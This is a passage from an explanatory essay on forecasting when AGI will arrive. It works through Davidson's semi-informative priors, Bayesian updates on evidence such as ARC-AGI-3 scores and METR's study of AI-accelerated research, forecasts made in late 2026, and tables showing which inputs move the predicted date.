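and gives a date of about May 2028. If the uplift was only 1.04x, roughly his lower bound, the same sum gives 44 months and a date in the spring of 2030. So the answer is not very sensitive to the starting measurement. It is much more sensitive to the assumption that nothing stops the curve before 20x, which is exactly what someone who believes in a missing idea would dispute.

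Davidson's framework can also fail mathematically when evidence of progress is strong. Suppose a forecaster becomes 90% confident that AGI will arrive within ten years. With one virtual success, her median wait $M$ must satisfy $M/(M+10)=0.1$, so she has to give AGI even odds of arriving within 1.1 years, or about thirteen months. Because the distribution has a long tail, it can't put 90% of the probability within ten years any other way. A forecaster this confident in a deadline therefore needs something like the log-uniform prior instead.

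### Ruling out the near future

Davidson's simplest way to add some of the evidence about AI progress is to update the model as if the next few years had already passed without AGI. In 2021 he suggested that the state of AI research might rule out AGI for five years. Conditioning on no AGI by the end of 2025, instead of 2020, cut his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

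The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the calendar-year model with one virtual success. If AGI has not arrived by the end of year $Y$, its chance of arriving by the end of 2036 is

$$\frac{2036-Y}{M+80}$$

With his first-trial probability of 1/300, $M$ is 299, so each year ruled out lowers the chance by 1/379, or 0.26 percentage points. The chance is 4.2% from the end of 2020, 2.9% from the end of 2025 and 2.1% from the end of 2028. His central estimate fell by a larger proportion because it averages several models, some of which start counting so late that five more failures greatly lengthen a short record.

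This method can only lower a forecast for a fixed date. The chance of success by time $b$, given failure up to $a$, is $1-S(b)/S(a)$, which can't rise as $a$ gets closer to $b$. A forecaster who thinks AI is advancing faster than expected can't include that judgment. People also no longer agree on which years can be ruled out. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that anyone who gives superintelligence no significant chance of arriving in 2027 is making a clear mistake.

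### Weighing whether an idea is missing

A second method uses the evidence to revise $q$, the probability that AGI needs an idea nobody has had. The alternative is that known methods will suffice once developers supply more inputs. For any result, the forecaster asks how probable it was under each hypothesis. If those probabilities are $L_m$ (missing) and $L_s$ (known methods suffice), Bayes' rule gives

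$$q_{\text{new}}=\frac{q\,L_m}{q\,L_m+(1-q)\,L_s}$$

Suppose she starts at even odds and sees a result that had a probability of 0.4 if an idea is missing and 0.9 if known methods suffice. Then

$$q_{\text{new}}=\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.9}\approx 31\%$$

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Probabilities of 0.04 and 0.09 would have given the same answer, so a result that is very unlikely on both views can still be modest evidence. Someone who started at 80% confidence would end at 64%.

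In the running example of the joint model, where AGI needs enough compute as well as any missing idea, the fall from 50% to 31% raises the chance of AGI by 2040 from 47% to 56%.

Each year without AGI pushes $q$ the other way. In the same example, AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 if known methods suffice and a 24% chance if an idea is missing. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2040, a forecaster who began at even odds should put the chance that an idea is missing at 72%. Her confidence in known methods can therefore rise whenever models beat a benchmark, even though it drops with each year that AGI does not arrive.

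### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out how they operate. People can solve all of them. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness (the software around the model), which the foundation uses to compare models on equal terms. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

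The case for known methods rests on the ability to learn new rules on the spot, which language models had seemed to lack. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, called these models a dead end for AGI and said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. (Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* repeated this old remark in October 2026 and added that no language model had come close on the benchmark, which was out of date by then.) Anyone who believed both that language models were a dead end and that these tests would show it should have thought a score above 60% within six months very unlikely. If she started out 50% confident in that view and gave such a score a 5% chance under it, against 50% if known methods suffice, her confidence falls to 9%.

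On the opposite reading, the result shows only that companies can solve a famous test they care about, in this case after six months of work. AI systems also beat earlier versions of ARC-AGI without AGI following, and the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. A forecaster who expected this result should give it almost the same probability under both hypotheses, so her $q$ barely changes.

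The jump to 99.9% is just as ambiguous. It could mean that ordinary engineering around the model was enough to close the remaining gap, or that the model still depends on people to design its memory. A third possibility is that somebody found an important idea between March and September. In that case an idea was missing in March, and another may still have been missing in September.

### Research inside the companies

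The evidence on research autonomy comes from the companies and one outside investigation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, and saw no significant bottlenecks ahead. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI.

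Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI systems are far less autonomous on real research than benchmarks suggest. Using data published by OpenAI and Google, he estimates that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks that take about nine. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are more than thirty times longer, and he says the gap has widened since June. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Their finding doesn't contradict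 METR's, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments while its training runs grow at the old pace.

Naam's figures and METR's could both be right, because an AI that handles thousands of short tasks well can double the speed of a laboratory in which people still choose the direction. How much this helps to find a missing idea depends on which part of the work the AI does. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's conclusion as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Someone who thinks an idea is missing would expect this, but so would someone who thinks known methods are sufficient and a year or two from succeeding.

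Faster research should also help researchers find any missing idea sooner, whatever the value of $q$. If $q$ is 31% and the rate of discovery in the running example doubles from 3% to 6% a year, the chance of AGI by 2040 rises from 56% to 61%.

### The same results, different answers

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known advocate of the view that AI is missing an idea. He now runs a company, AMI Labs, that works on an alternative. He told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough would come from "world models", systems that predict how the physical world will respond to actions, according to IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*. He noted that teenagers learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but nobody has built a fully self-driving car. In Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, he argues that a four-year-old's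 eyes have sent her brain at least as much data as a large language model trains on. By his figures, the model trains on about 20 trillion fragments of text, or roughly 60 terabytes, while the child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in 2 megabytes a second.

LeCun expects language models to do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. New results in those fields are therefore about as likely on his view as on his opponents', and give him no reason to change his mind. A robot that could do housework without special training would give him a reason. But Davidson's AGI only has to do cognitive tasks, so a forecaster could agree with LeCun about robots and still think known methods will reach AGI in Davidson's sense.

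The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic, disputed in September that Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). His claim is weaker than saying an idea is missing, since a system can fall short of AGI through lack of scale.

In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked the forecasts he had published in March 2025. He had expected four drivers of progress to keep working through 2028: larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, more computation when a model answers, and better software for agents. So far, all four have. His figures for the end of 2026 were too low, as were most other people's. For example, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in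 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

These misses show that many people expected slower progress on benchmarks. They are evidence against a missing idea only for someone who expected its absence to hold benchmark scores down. The table shows how much this expectation matters, using two invented forecasters who both start with a 50% probability that an idea is missing and accept the same three facts. Each cell gives the probability of the result if an idea is missing, followed by its probability if known methods suffice.

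| Result | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 rises from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| AI roughly doubles the pace of progress at Anthropic | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.7 |
| On real research tasks, 80% success only up to about 16 minutes | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.4 |
| Chance that an idea is missing, after all three | 21% | 63% |
| AGI by 2040 in the running example | 61% | 41% |

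None of the individual numbers is implausible, yet the two forecasters' estimates move in opposite directions from where they began. Collecting more results of the same kind would not settle their disagreement, because they would still interpret those results differently.

The table also multiplies the ratios for the three results as if the results were independent. The first two probably aren't, since the same better models produced both. If the first forecaster thought the speed-up was nearly certain given the ARC-AGI-3 score, and gave it a ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.5, she would finish at 32%.

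Forecasters can make this less arbitrary by writing down their probabilities before they see the results. A forecaster who gives every result the same probability under both hypotheses is in the same position as Davidson's isolated forecaster, who learns only from whether AGI has arrived.

### When people disagree about whether it has happened

All the waiting-time models need an event that clearly has or hasn't happened. Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers see on a distant mountain. From below, it makes sense to talk about being inside the cloud, but as they climb, the air gradually gets hazier and they can't say at which step they entered. The idea of being inside the cloud was useful for planning the route but is much less useful near its boundary. Ord thinks it is already debatable whether AI has reached AGI, and mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued it had. His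 own bar is somewhat higher.

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the Korean blogger Lee (2026) asks how anyone will grade that prediction. The report grades its own predictions each year, and it scored the previous ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. Its rule is that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has no stated conditions to check.

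A vague line weakens what anyone can learn from failure. Take the forecaster who in 1956 thought yearly hazards of 1% and 10% equally likely. Seventy years without AGI had a 49% chance at the lower hazard and a 0.06% chance at the higher one, which favours the lower by about 790 to 1. Now suppose there was a 10% chance that people would have raised the bar whenever a system reached it, so that the record would read "no AGI" whatever happened. The two probabilities become

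$$0.1+0.9\times0.495\approx 0.545, \qquad 0.1+0.9\times0.0006\approx 0.101$$

and the record favours the lower hazard by only 5.4 to 1. In fact a system that could do virtually every cognitive task at human cost would be hard to explain away, so 10% may be too high for Davidson's definition. It may be too low for looser ones.

Some forecasters replace AGI with a narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the "automated coder", a milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is more precisely defined than AGI, but no company will ever face that choice, so outsiders must still judge whether the condition holds.

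The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks when more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists. Anyone can check whether this has happened, although it measures opinion and may lag behind the technology. The panel's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. This definition allows higher costs and lower performance than Davidson's.

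A few years' disagreement about when AI crosses the threshold for AGI can decide whether a forecast of AGI in 2027 was right, but it hardly matters when the median wait is 299 years.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel's majority will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, gave a median of 2047, also on the condition that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

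Metaculus, a site that pools public forecasts, gave much earlier dates. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed median forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gives the February medians as February 2028 and July 2033, so the first forecast had moved six months later and the second nine months earlier.

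Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that disagreement among well-informed people is a reason for a wide distribution, since anyone with a narrow one would have to believe that the others were unlikely to be seeing more clearly. He notes that Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI at the level of top human experts but still gave it a one in ten chance of taking more than about 25 years.

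The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think the aircraft in Fallenstein and Mennen's analogy is already taxiing. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of reaching the first milestone in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. He also thinks much of the sudden revision corrects a failure to believe what the companies had been saying for months.

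No choice of first-trial probability can reproduce most of these forecasts. With one virtual success, calendar-year trials and seventy failures, the chance for 2027 can't exceed 1/71, or 1.4%, even for someone who was certain in 1956 that AGI would come in the first year. The next table shows how strong the evidence of progress would have to be to match these forecasts, starting from Davidson's 1/300 prior at the end of 2026. The last column gives how many times more probable that evidence must be if the milestone arrives by the date than if it doesn't.

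| Forecast | Chance given | Chance on the 1/300 prior | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, AGI by 2039 | 20% | 3.4% | 7 |
| Ord, transformative AI by 2038 | 50% | 3.1% | 31 |
| Metaculus, first general AI by October 2032 | 50% | 1.5% | 64 |
| AI Futures Project, all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% | 0.27% | 200–690 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because their milestones differ. A prior that counts trials in researcher-years would roughly halve the figures in the last column. The result with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 had a strength of 2.25, and about seven independent results of that strength would be needed to raise the last row's 0.27% to even odds.

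Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source, and they estimate from it that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They kept the model and discarded the simulated futures that didn't match the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for an AI that could replace a company's researchers. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later because the implied growth was slower. Both dates come from the small share of simulations that matched a result to which the model had given a low probability, and the group has not yet worked out why the model was wrong.

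## Combining the models and finding which inputs move the date

A forecaster who can't choose between these models can use several at once and give each a weight. The set of weights is a hyperprior, a prior over models that are themselves priors. Suppose model $i$ had weight $w_i$ in 1956 and survival function $S_i(t)$. The combined survival function is the weighted average:

$$S(t)=\sum_i w_i\,S_i(t)$$

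After $a$ failed years, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to those failures, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$w_i \;\rightarrow\; \frac{w_i\,S_i(a)}{S(a)}$$

The chance of success by $b$ is $1-S(b)/S(a)$, as for a single model.

Davidson uses the example of a red button to explain why the weights have to change. Suppose God has flipped a coin. Each press of the button has an 80% chance of making a popping sound if the coin landed heads, and a 1% chance if it landed tails. Before the first press, the chance of a sound is the average, 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the chance of heads falls from 50% to 17%, because silence was much more likely under tails. The chance of a sound on the next press then falls to 14%.

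A forecaster who kept her weights fixed would contradict herself. Consider a second version of the button, where heads means a 50% chance of a sound on each press and tails means the button never makes one. With fixed weights of 50%, she gives every press a 25% chance, so her chance of three silent presses is $0.75^3$, or 42%, and her chance of a sound within three presses is 58%. But she also believes there is a 50% chance that the button never works, so the chance of a sound can't exceed 50% however often she presses. Someone could offer her bets based on both beliefs and win money from her whatever the button did. If she updates her weights after each silent press, her chances for the three presses are 25%, 17% and 10%, which combine to a 44% chance of a sound.

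Davidson admits he first thought that updating the weights was optional and that fixed weights might even be better. This mistake is easy to make with AGI models, because it consists of averaging the models' current forecasts using their original weights.

### What failure does to the weights

Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, with calendar-year trials and one virtual success.

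| First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight at the end of 2020 | AGI in 2021–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

Averaging the last column with equal weights gives 9.5%, and averaging it with the updated weights gives 5.4%. Most of the difference comes from the most optimistic model, which contributes nearly two-thirds of the 9.5% but has little weight after the update on 64 years of failure. The update matters less within Davidson's preferred range. With equal starting weights on 1/100 and 1/1000, it lowers the forecast only from 5.2% to 4.4%.

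He also combines models that measure effort in different units, with half the weight on calendar-year trials at 1/300 and half on a second rule. If the second rule counts trials in compute and treats one doubling of compute as equal to one doubling of research, its weight falls from 50% to 23%, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 13% to 8.3%. If the second rule is his evolutionary model, in which AGI was impossible until a training run passed $10^{21}$ FLOP, its weight rises slightly and the forecast rises from 13% to 14%.

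Late-starting models keep their weight because they assign almost no chance of success to the years that passed without it. This is legitimate if the forecaster would have given them the same weight in 1956. Davidson says that the initial weights must ignore the record of failure. That rule is hard to follow for a start date that somebody proposed after seeing the record, because a forecaster in 1956 would have had to spread that weight over many possible start dates.

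Updating the weights also adds to the updating within each model, so a forecaster who thought a single model updated on failure at the right rate will find that the mixture updates slightly too fast. Davidson calculates that raising the number of virtual successes by about 0.2 would correct this. In the very long run the mixture behaves like whichever of its models has the fewest virtual successes, because that model has the longest tail.

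### If AGI might be impossible

With any of Davidson's priors, the chance of continued failure shrinks to zero as research inputs grow without limit, so AGI is certain to arrive eventually. To allow for the possibility that it never does, he adds a model that gives "no AGI" a probability of 1 in every year. Years without AGI can never lower this model's weight. The table shows the effect of giving it a starting weight of 20%.

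| First-trial probability | Weight on impossibility at the end of 2020 | AGI in 2021–2036, 20% initially on impossibility | AGI in 2021–2036, impossibility excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

Beyond a certain point, thinking AGI was easier in 1956 makes it less likely now. Someone who expected quick success has to explain 64 years of failure, and impossibility is the explanation that fits best. If the starting weight on impossibility is 20% and 2026 ends without AGI, the chance of AGI in 2027–2036 is

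$$\frac{8M}{(M+80)(M+14)}$$

where $M$ is the median wait that the forecaster expected in 1956. The largest value this can take is 5.0%, when $M$ is about 33 years. No choice of starting difficulty can raise her forecast above that while she counts calendar years from 1956.

Davidson also raises the weight on impossibility to account for the less extreme view that AGI has too many independent requirements to be achieved with a century of work, rather than modelling that view separately.

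### Davidson's overall estimates

His final figures combine all of these pieces. The table gives his three sets of inputs, with the weights before any updating.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar-year trials | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-year trials | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute trials | 0% | 30% | 40% |
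| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5.3% | 20% | 35% |

He rounds the probability of AGI to 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). He set the weights by intuition, and he calls the low and high cases quite extreme because each combines several pessimistic or several optimistic choices. The high case puts most of its weight on late start dates. In the low case, every component gave at least a 90% chance of no AGI by 2020. The weights therefore hardly changed when AGI had not arrived by then, and the pessimism came from the initial assumptions.

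More than a third of the central estimate for 2100 comes from the first sixteen years. This is because Davidson assumes that the number of researchers grows 11% a year until 2036 and 4.3% a year afterwards, and that spending on the largest training run stops rising in 2036. Epoch AI gives the central curve as about 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050, reaching 50% some time after 2100.

These estimates date from the end of 2020. The same formula can update his central weights to the end of 2026, assuming no AGI by then and taking Grok 4's $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP as the largest training run. The weight on impossibility rises from its initial 10% to 14%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 3.1% if compute reaches his central forecast for that year, and 4.6% if it reaches his $100 billion case.

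### Eight models from one starting point

The next table compares eight models. All of them assume that 2026 ends without AGI, which makes seventy failed years since 1956. The first four use one virtual success. None of them gives any weight to AGI being impossible.

| Model | Inputs | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar-year trials | First-trial probability 1/2 | 12% | 25% | 51% | 2097 |
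| Calendar-year trials | First-trial probability 1/100 | 5.6% | 12% | 30% | 2195 |
| Calendar-year trials | First-trial probability 1/300 | 2.6% | 6.1% | 17% | 2395 |
| Researcher-year trials | 1/300; field grows 11% a year to 2036, then 4.3% | 5.0% | 9.7% | 19% | 2462 |
| Constant hazard | 1 in 170 a year | 5.7% | 13% | 35% | 2144 |
| Log-uniform over compute | 80% spread between $10^{21}$ and $10^{41}$ FLOP, 20% beyond; $100 billion case by 2036, then only cheaper hardware | 16% | 25% | 56% | about 2090 |
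| Three ideas in sequence | Eight years each on average, none found yet | 13% | 58% | over 99% | 2048 |
| Joint model | 50% chance that an idea is missing, found at 3% a year; compute sufficient at a random point in the next twenty years | 31% | 76% | 95% | 2041 |

In the log-uniform model, Grok 4 is again the largest run so far, and the price of compute halves every 2.5 years after 2036.

The models' probabilities differ by a factor of twelve for 2036, and for 2100 they range from unlikely to nearly certain. The last two rows give the earliest dates because the forecaster treats the rates as known. If she assumes that the search is only now under way, seventy years of failure don't lower a rate of 3% a year, and with a known rate a long wait is very unlikely. The eight years and the 3% are illustrations that no reference class supports. If ideas had been arriving at 3% a year since 1956,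 seventy failures in a row would have had only a 12% chance, so a hyperprior that included a 3% rate since 1956 would by now give it much less weight.

The researcher-year model shows why a single date can mislead. It gives AGI almost twice the chance of arriving by 2036 that the matching calendar-year model does, yet its even-odds date, 2462, is 67 years later. Fast growth up to 2036 adds chances of success, but it also means that researchers have already failed more often. Even 2462 is too early, because it assumes 4.3% growth for more than four centuries, and there would not be enough people to sustain that.

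### Which inputs matter most

To rank the inputs, the next table varies one at a time over a plausible range and holds the others fixed. Rows use the calendar-year model with a first-trial probability of 1/300 unless marked otherwise.

| Input varied | Range | AGI by 2036 | Ratio | AGI by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ideas known to remain (Laplace's prior on each) | Three to one | 0.2–12% | 66 | 13–51% | 3.8 |
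| Starting difficulty | First-trial probability 1/1000 to 1/100 | 0.9–5.6% | 6.0 | 6.5–30% | 4.7 |
| Growth forecast (researcher-year trials) | Workforce constant from 2027, or doubling yearly to 2036 and then constant | 3.5–20% | 5.8 | 9.8–31% | 3.1 |
| Upper bound on difficulty (log-uniform over compute) | $10^{50}$ to $10^{35}$ FLOP | 10–26% | 2.6 | 35–70% | 2.0 |
| Shape of the distribution | Five curves, described below | 2.6–4.5% | 1.7 | 17–28% | 1.7 |
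| Start-time | 5000 BC (early years weighted by technological progress) to 2000 | 1.9–3.0% | 1.5 | 13–19% | 1.5 |

For 2036, the number of ideas known to remain matters far more than any other input, because needing three ideas means multiplying three small probabilities. By 2100 each idea has had much longer to arrive, and starting difficulty matters most. Growth in research also matters less for distant dates. A burst of AI labour in the next ten years adds many trials quickly, but after that each further 1% increase in total research takes longer.

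The unit of effort follows the same pattern, affecting the 2036 estimate more than the 2100 one. With the 1/300 prior, the chance by 2036 is 2.6% counting calendar years, 5.0% counting researcher-years and 6.0% counting compute in the $100 billion case. By 2100 the three units give 17%, 19% and 18%. The estimates end up close together if growth in the inputs slows after 2036, as Davidson assumes.

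Start-time has the least effect of the inputs only because 1/300 is a low first-trial probability. At that value, ignoring every failure before 2027 would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 only to 3.2%. Start-time matters mainly to people who thought AGI would be easy and so would choose a higher first-trial probability. At 1/10, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 doubles the chance by 2036, from 11% to 22%.

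The ranking of the inputs depends partly on the range chosen for each. The range for starting difficulty is the one Davidson prefers, while the bounds on compute are less principled. Starting difficulty affects the even-odds date more than it affects any of the probabilities. Changing it from 1/100 to 1/1000 moves the date from 2195 to 3095.

### Does the mathematical form matter?

In his shorter summary, Davidson says that his results depend on the inputs to his framework and not on its mathematical form. There is good evidence for this when estimating the chance of AGI by 2036 with a smooth curve. The five curves in the table below all start in 1956 and assume no AGI by the end of 2026. Four give AGI a 25% chance in the first century of work, and the constant hazard gives 28%.

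| Shape | By 2036 | By 2100 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's prior, 1/300 | 2.6% | 17% | 2395 |
| Lognormal with the same median | 2.8% | 17% | 2394 |
| Constant hazard of 1/300 a year | 3.3% | 22% | 2234 |
| Two ideas needed, number found so far unknown | 3.4% | 22% | 2281 |
| Very many ideas needed, number found so far unknown | 4.5% | 28% | 2202 |

The lognormal again gives almost the same answers as Davidson's prior. The largest gap in the probabilities is a factor of 1.7, within the factor of two that he expected. However, the dates when the total probability reaches one half span nearly two centuries, because each decade holds only a few per cent of the probability and small differences add up over many decades. A median date from one of these models therefore depends heavily on the shape of the distribution.

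His claim fails even for 2036 in three cases. The first is when the forecaster knows how many ideas remain. The 3.4% in the two-idea row would rise to 5.6% if she learned that researchers had found one of the two ideas, and fall to 0.3% if she learned that they had found neither. With identical inputs, the two answers differ by a factor of eighteen for 2036 and just over three for 2100.

The claim also fails if difficulty has an upper bound, because Davidson's long-tailed prior can satisfy one only if it makes almost immediate success likely. If someone knows that AGI needs at least $10^{20}$ FLOP and is 90% sure it needs no more than $10^{40}$, the framework with one virtual success must give AGI a more than 50% chance by $10^{23}$ FLOP. The log-uniform prior avoids this. On the same compute forecast, it gives AGI a 16% chance by 2036 and 56% by 2100, while the prior that Davidson carries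 over from research gives 6% and 18%.

The remaining case is when inputs slow down. Suppose two rules both give a 5% chance of AGI by 2036, with the number of researchers growing 11% a year until then. One rule gives every 1% rise in total research the same unknown chance of success, and the other gives every researcher-year the same unknown chance. If the workforce stops growing in 2036, the chance of AGI between 2037 and 2100, given failure until then, is 9% under the first rule and 34% under the second. The rules were indistinguishable during the decade of steady growth, but they diverge once growth stops. Davidson could fairly reply that the definition of a trial is one of his inputs, so this case supports him. But choosing that input also means choosing how discovery responds to effort, which is what most people would mean by the form of a model.

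### Testing the priors on the past

The AGI record provides less evidence about starting difficulty than about any other input, because seventy failures hardly favour 1/1000 over 1/100. Other technologies could provide much more, so Davidson proposed testing his method on developments that people in 1920 expected. Nobody appears to have published such a test of his priors or of any other model here.

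The nearest thing to a test is *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, which lists 206 mathematical conjectures and the year each was posed. The plan is to wait a few years, then check whether the probabilities from Laplace's rule, which depend only on each conjecture's age, were about right. Even a finished result would tell us little about AGI, because it would test Laplace's rule, which Davidson rejects as too optimistic, on the reference class he trusts least. The test would also have to separate the rule's errors from the effect of AI systems, which began settling open problems in 2026.

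A small backtest could be useful. Suppose it covered twenty ambitious goals that research fields had set themselves by 1920. A first-trial probability of 1/100 predicts about ten successes by 2020, and 1/300 predicts about five. A forecaster who chose 1/100 if at least eight goals had succeeded and 1/300 otherwise would pick the wrong one of the two only 10% to 13% of the time, assuming the goals succeed or fail independently.

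The hard part is making the list of goals, which has to come from what people wrote in 1920 and include goals now forgotten because nothing came of them. Someone also has to decide which goals had a serious field behind them, since Davidson's case for 1/300 depends on that. People could dispute these judgements in the same way as his reference classes, but they could also check them against the documents.
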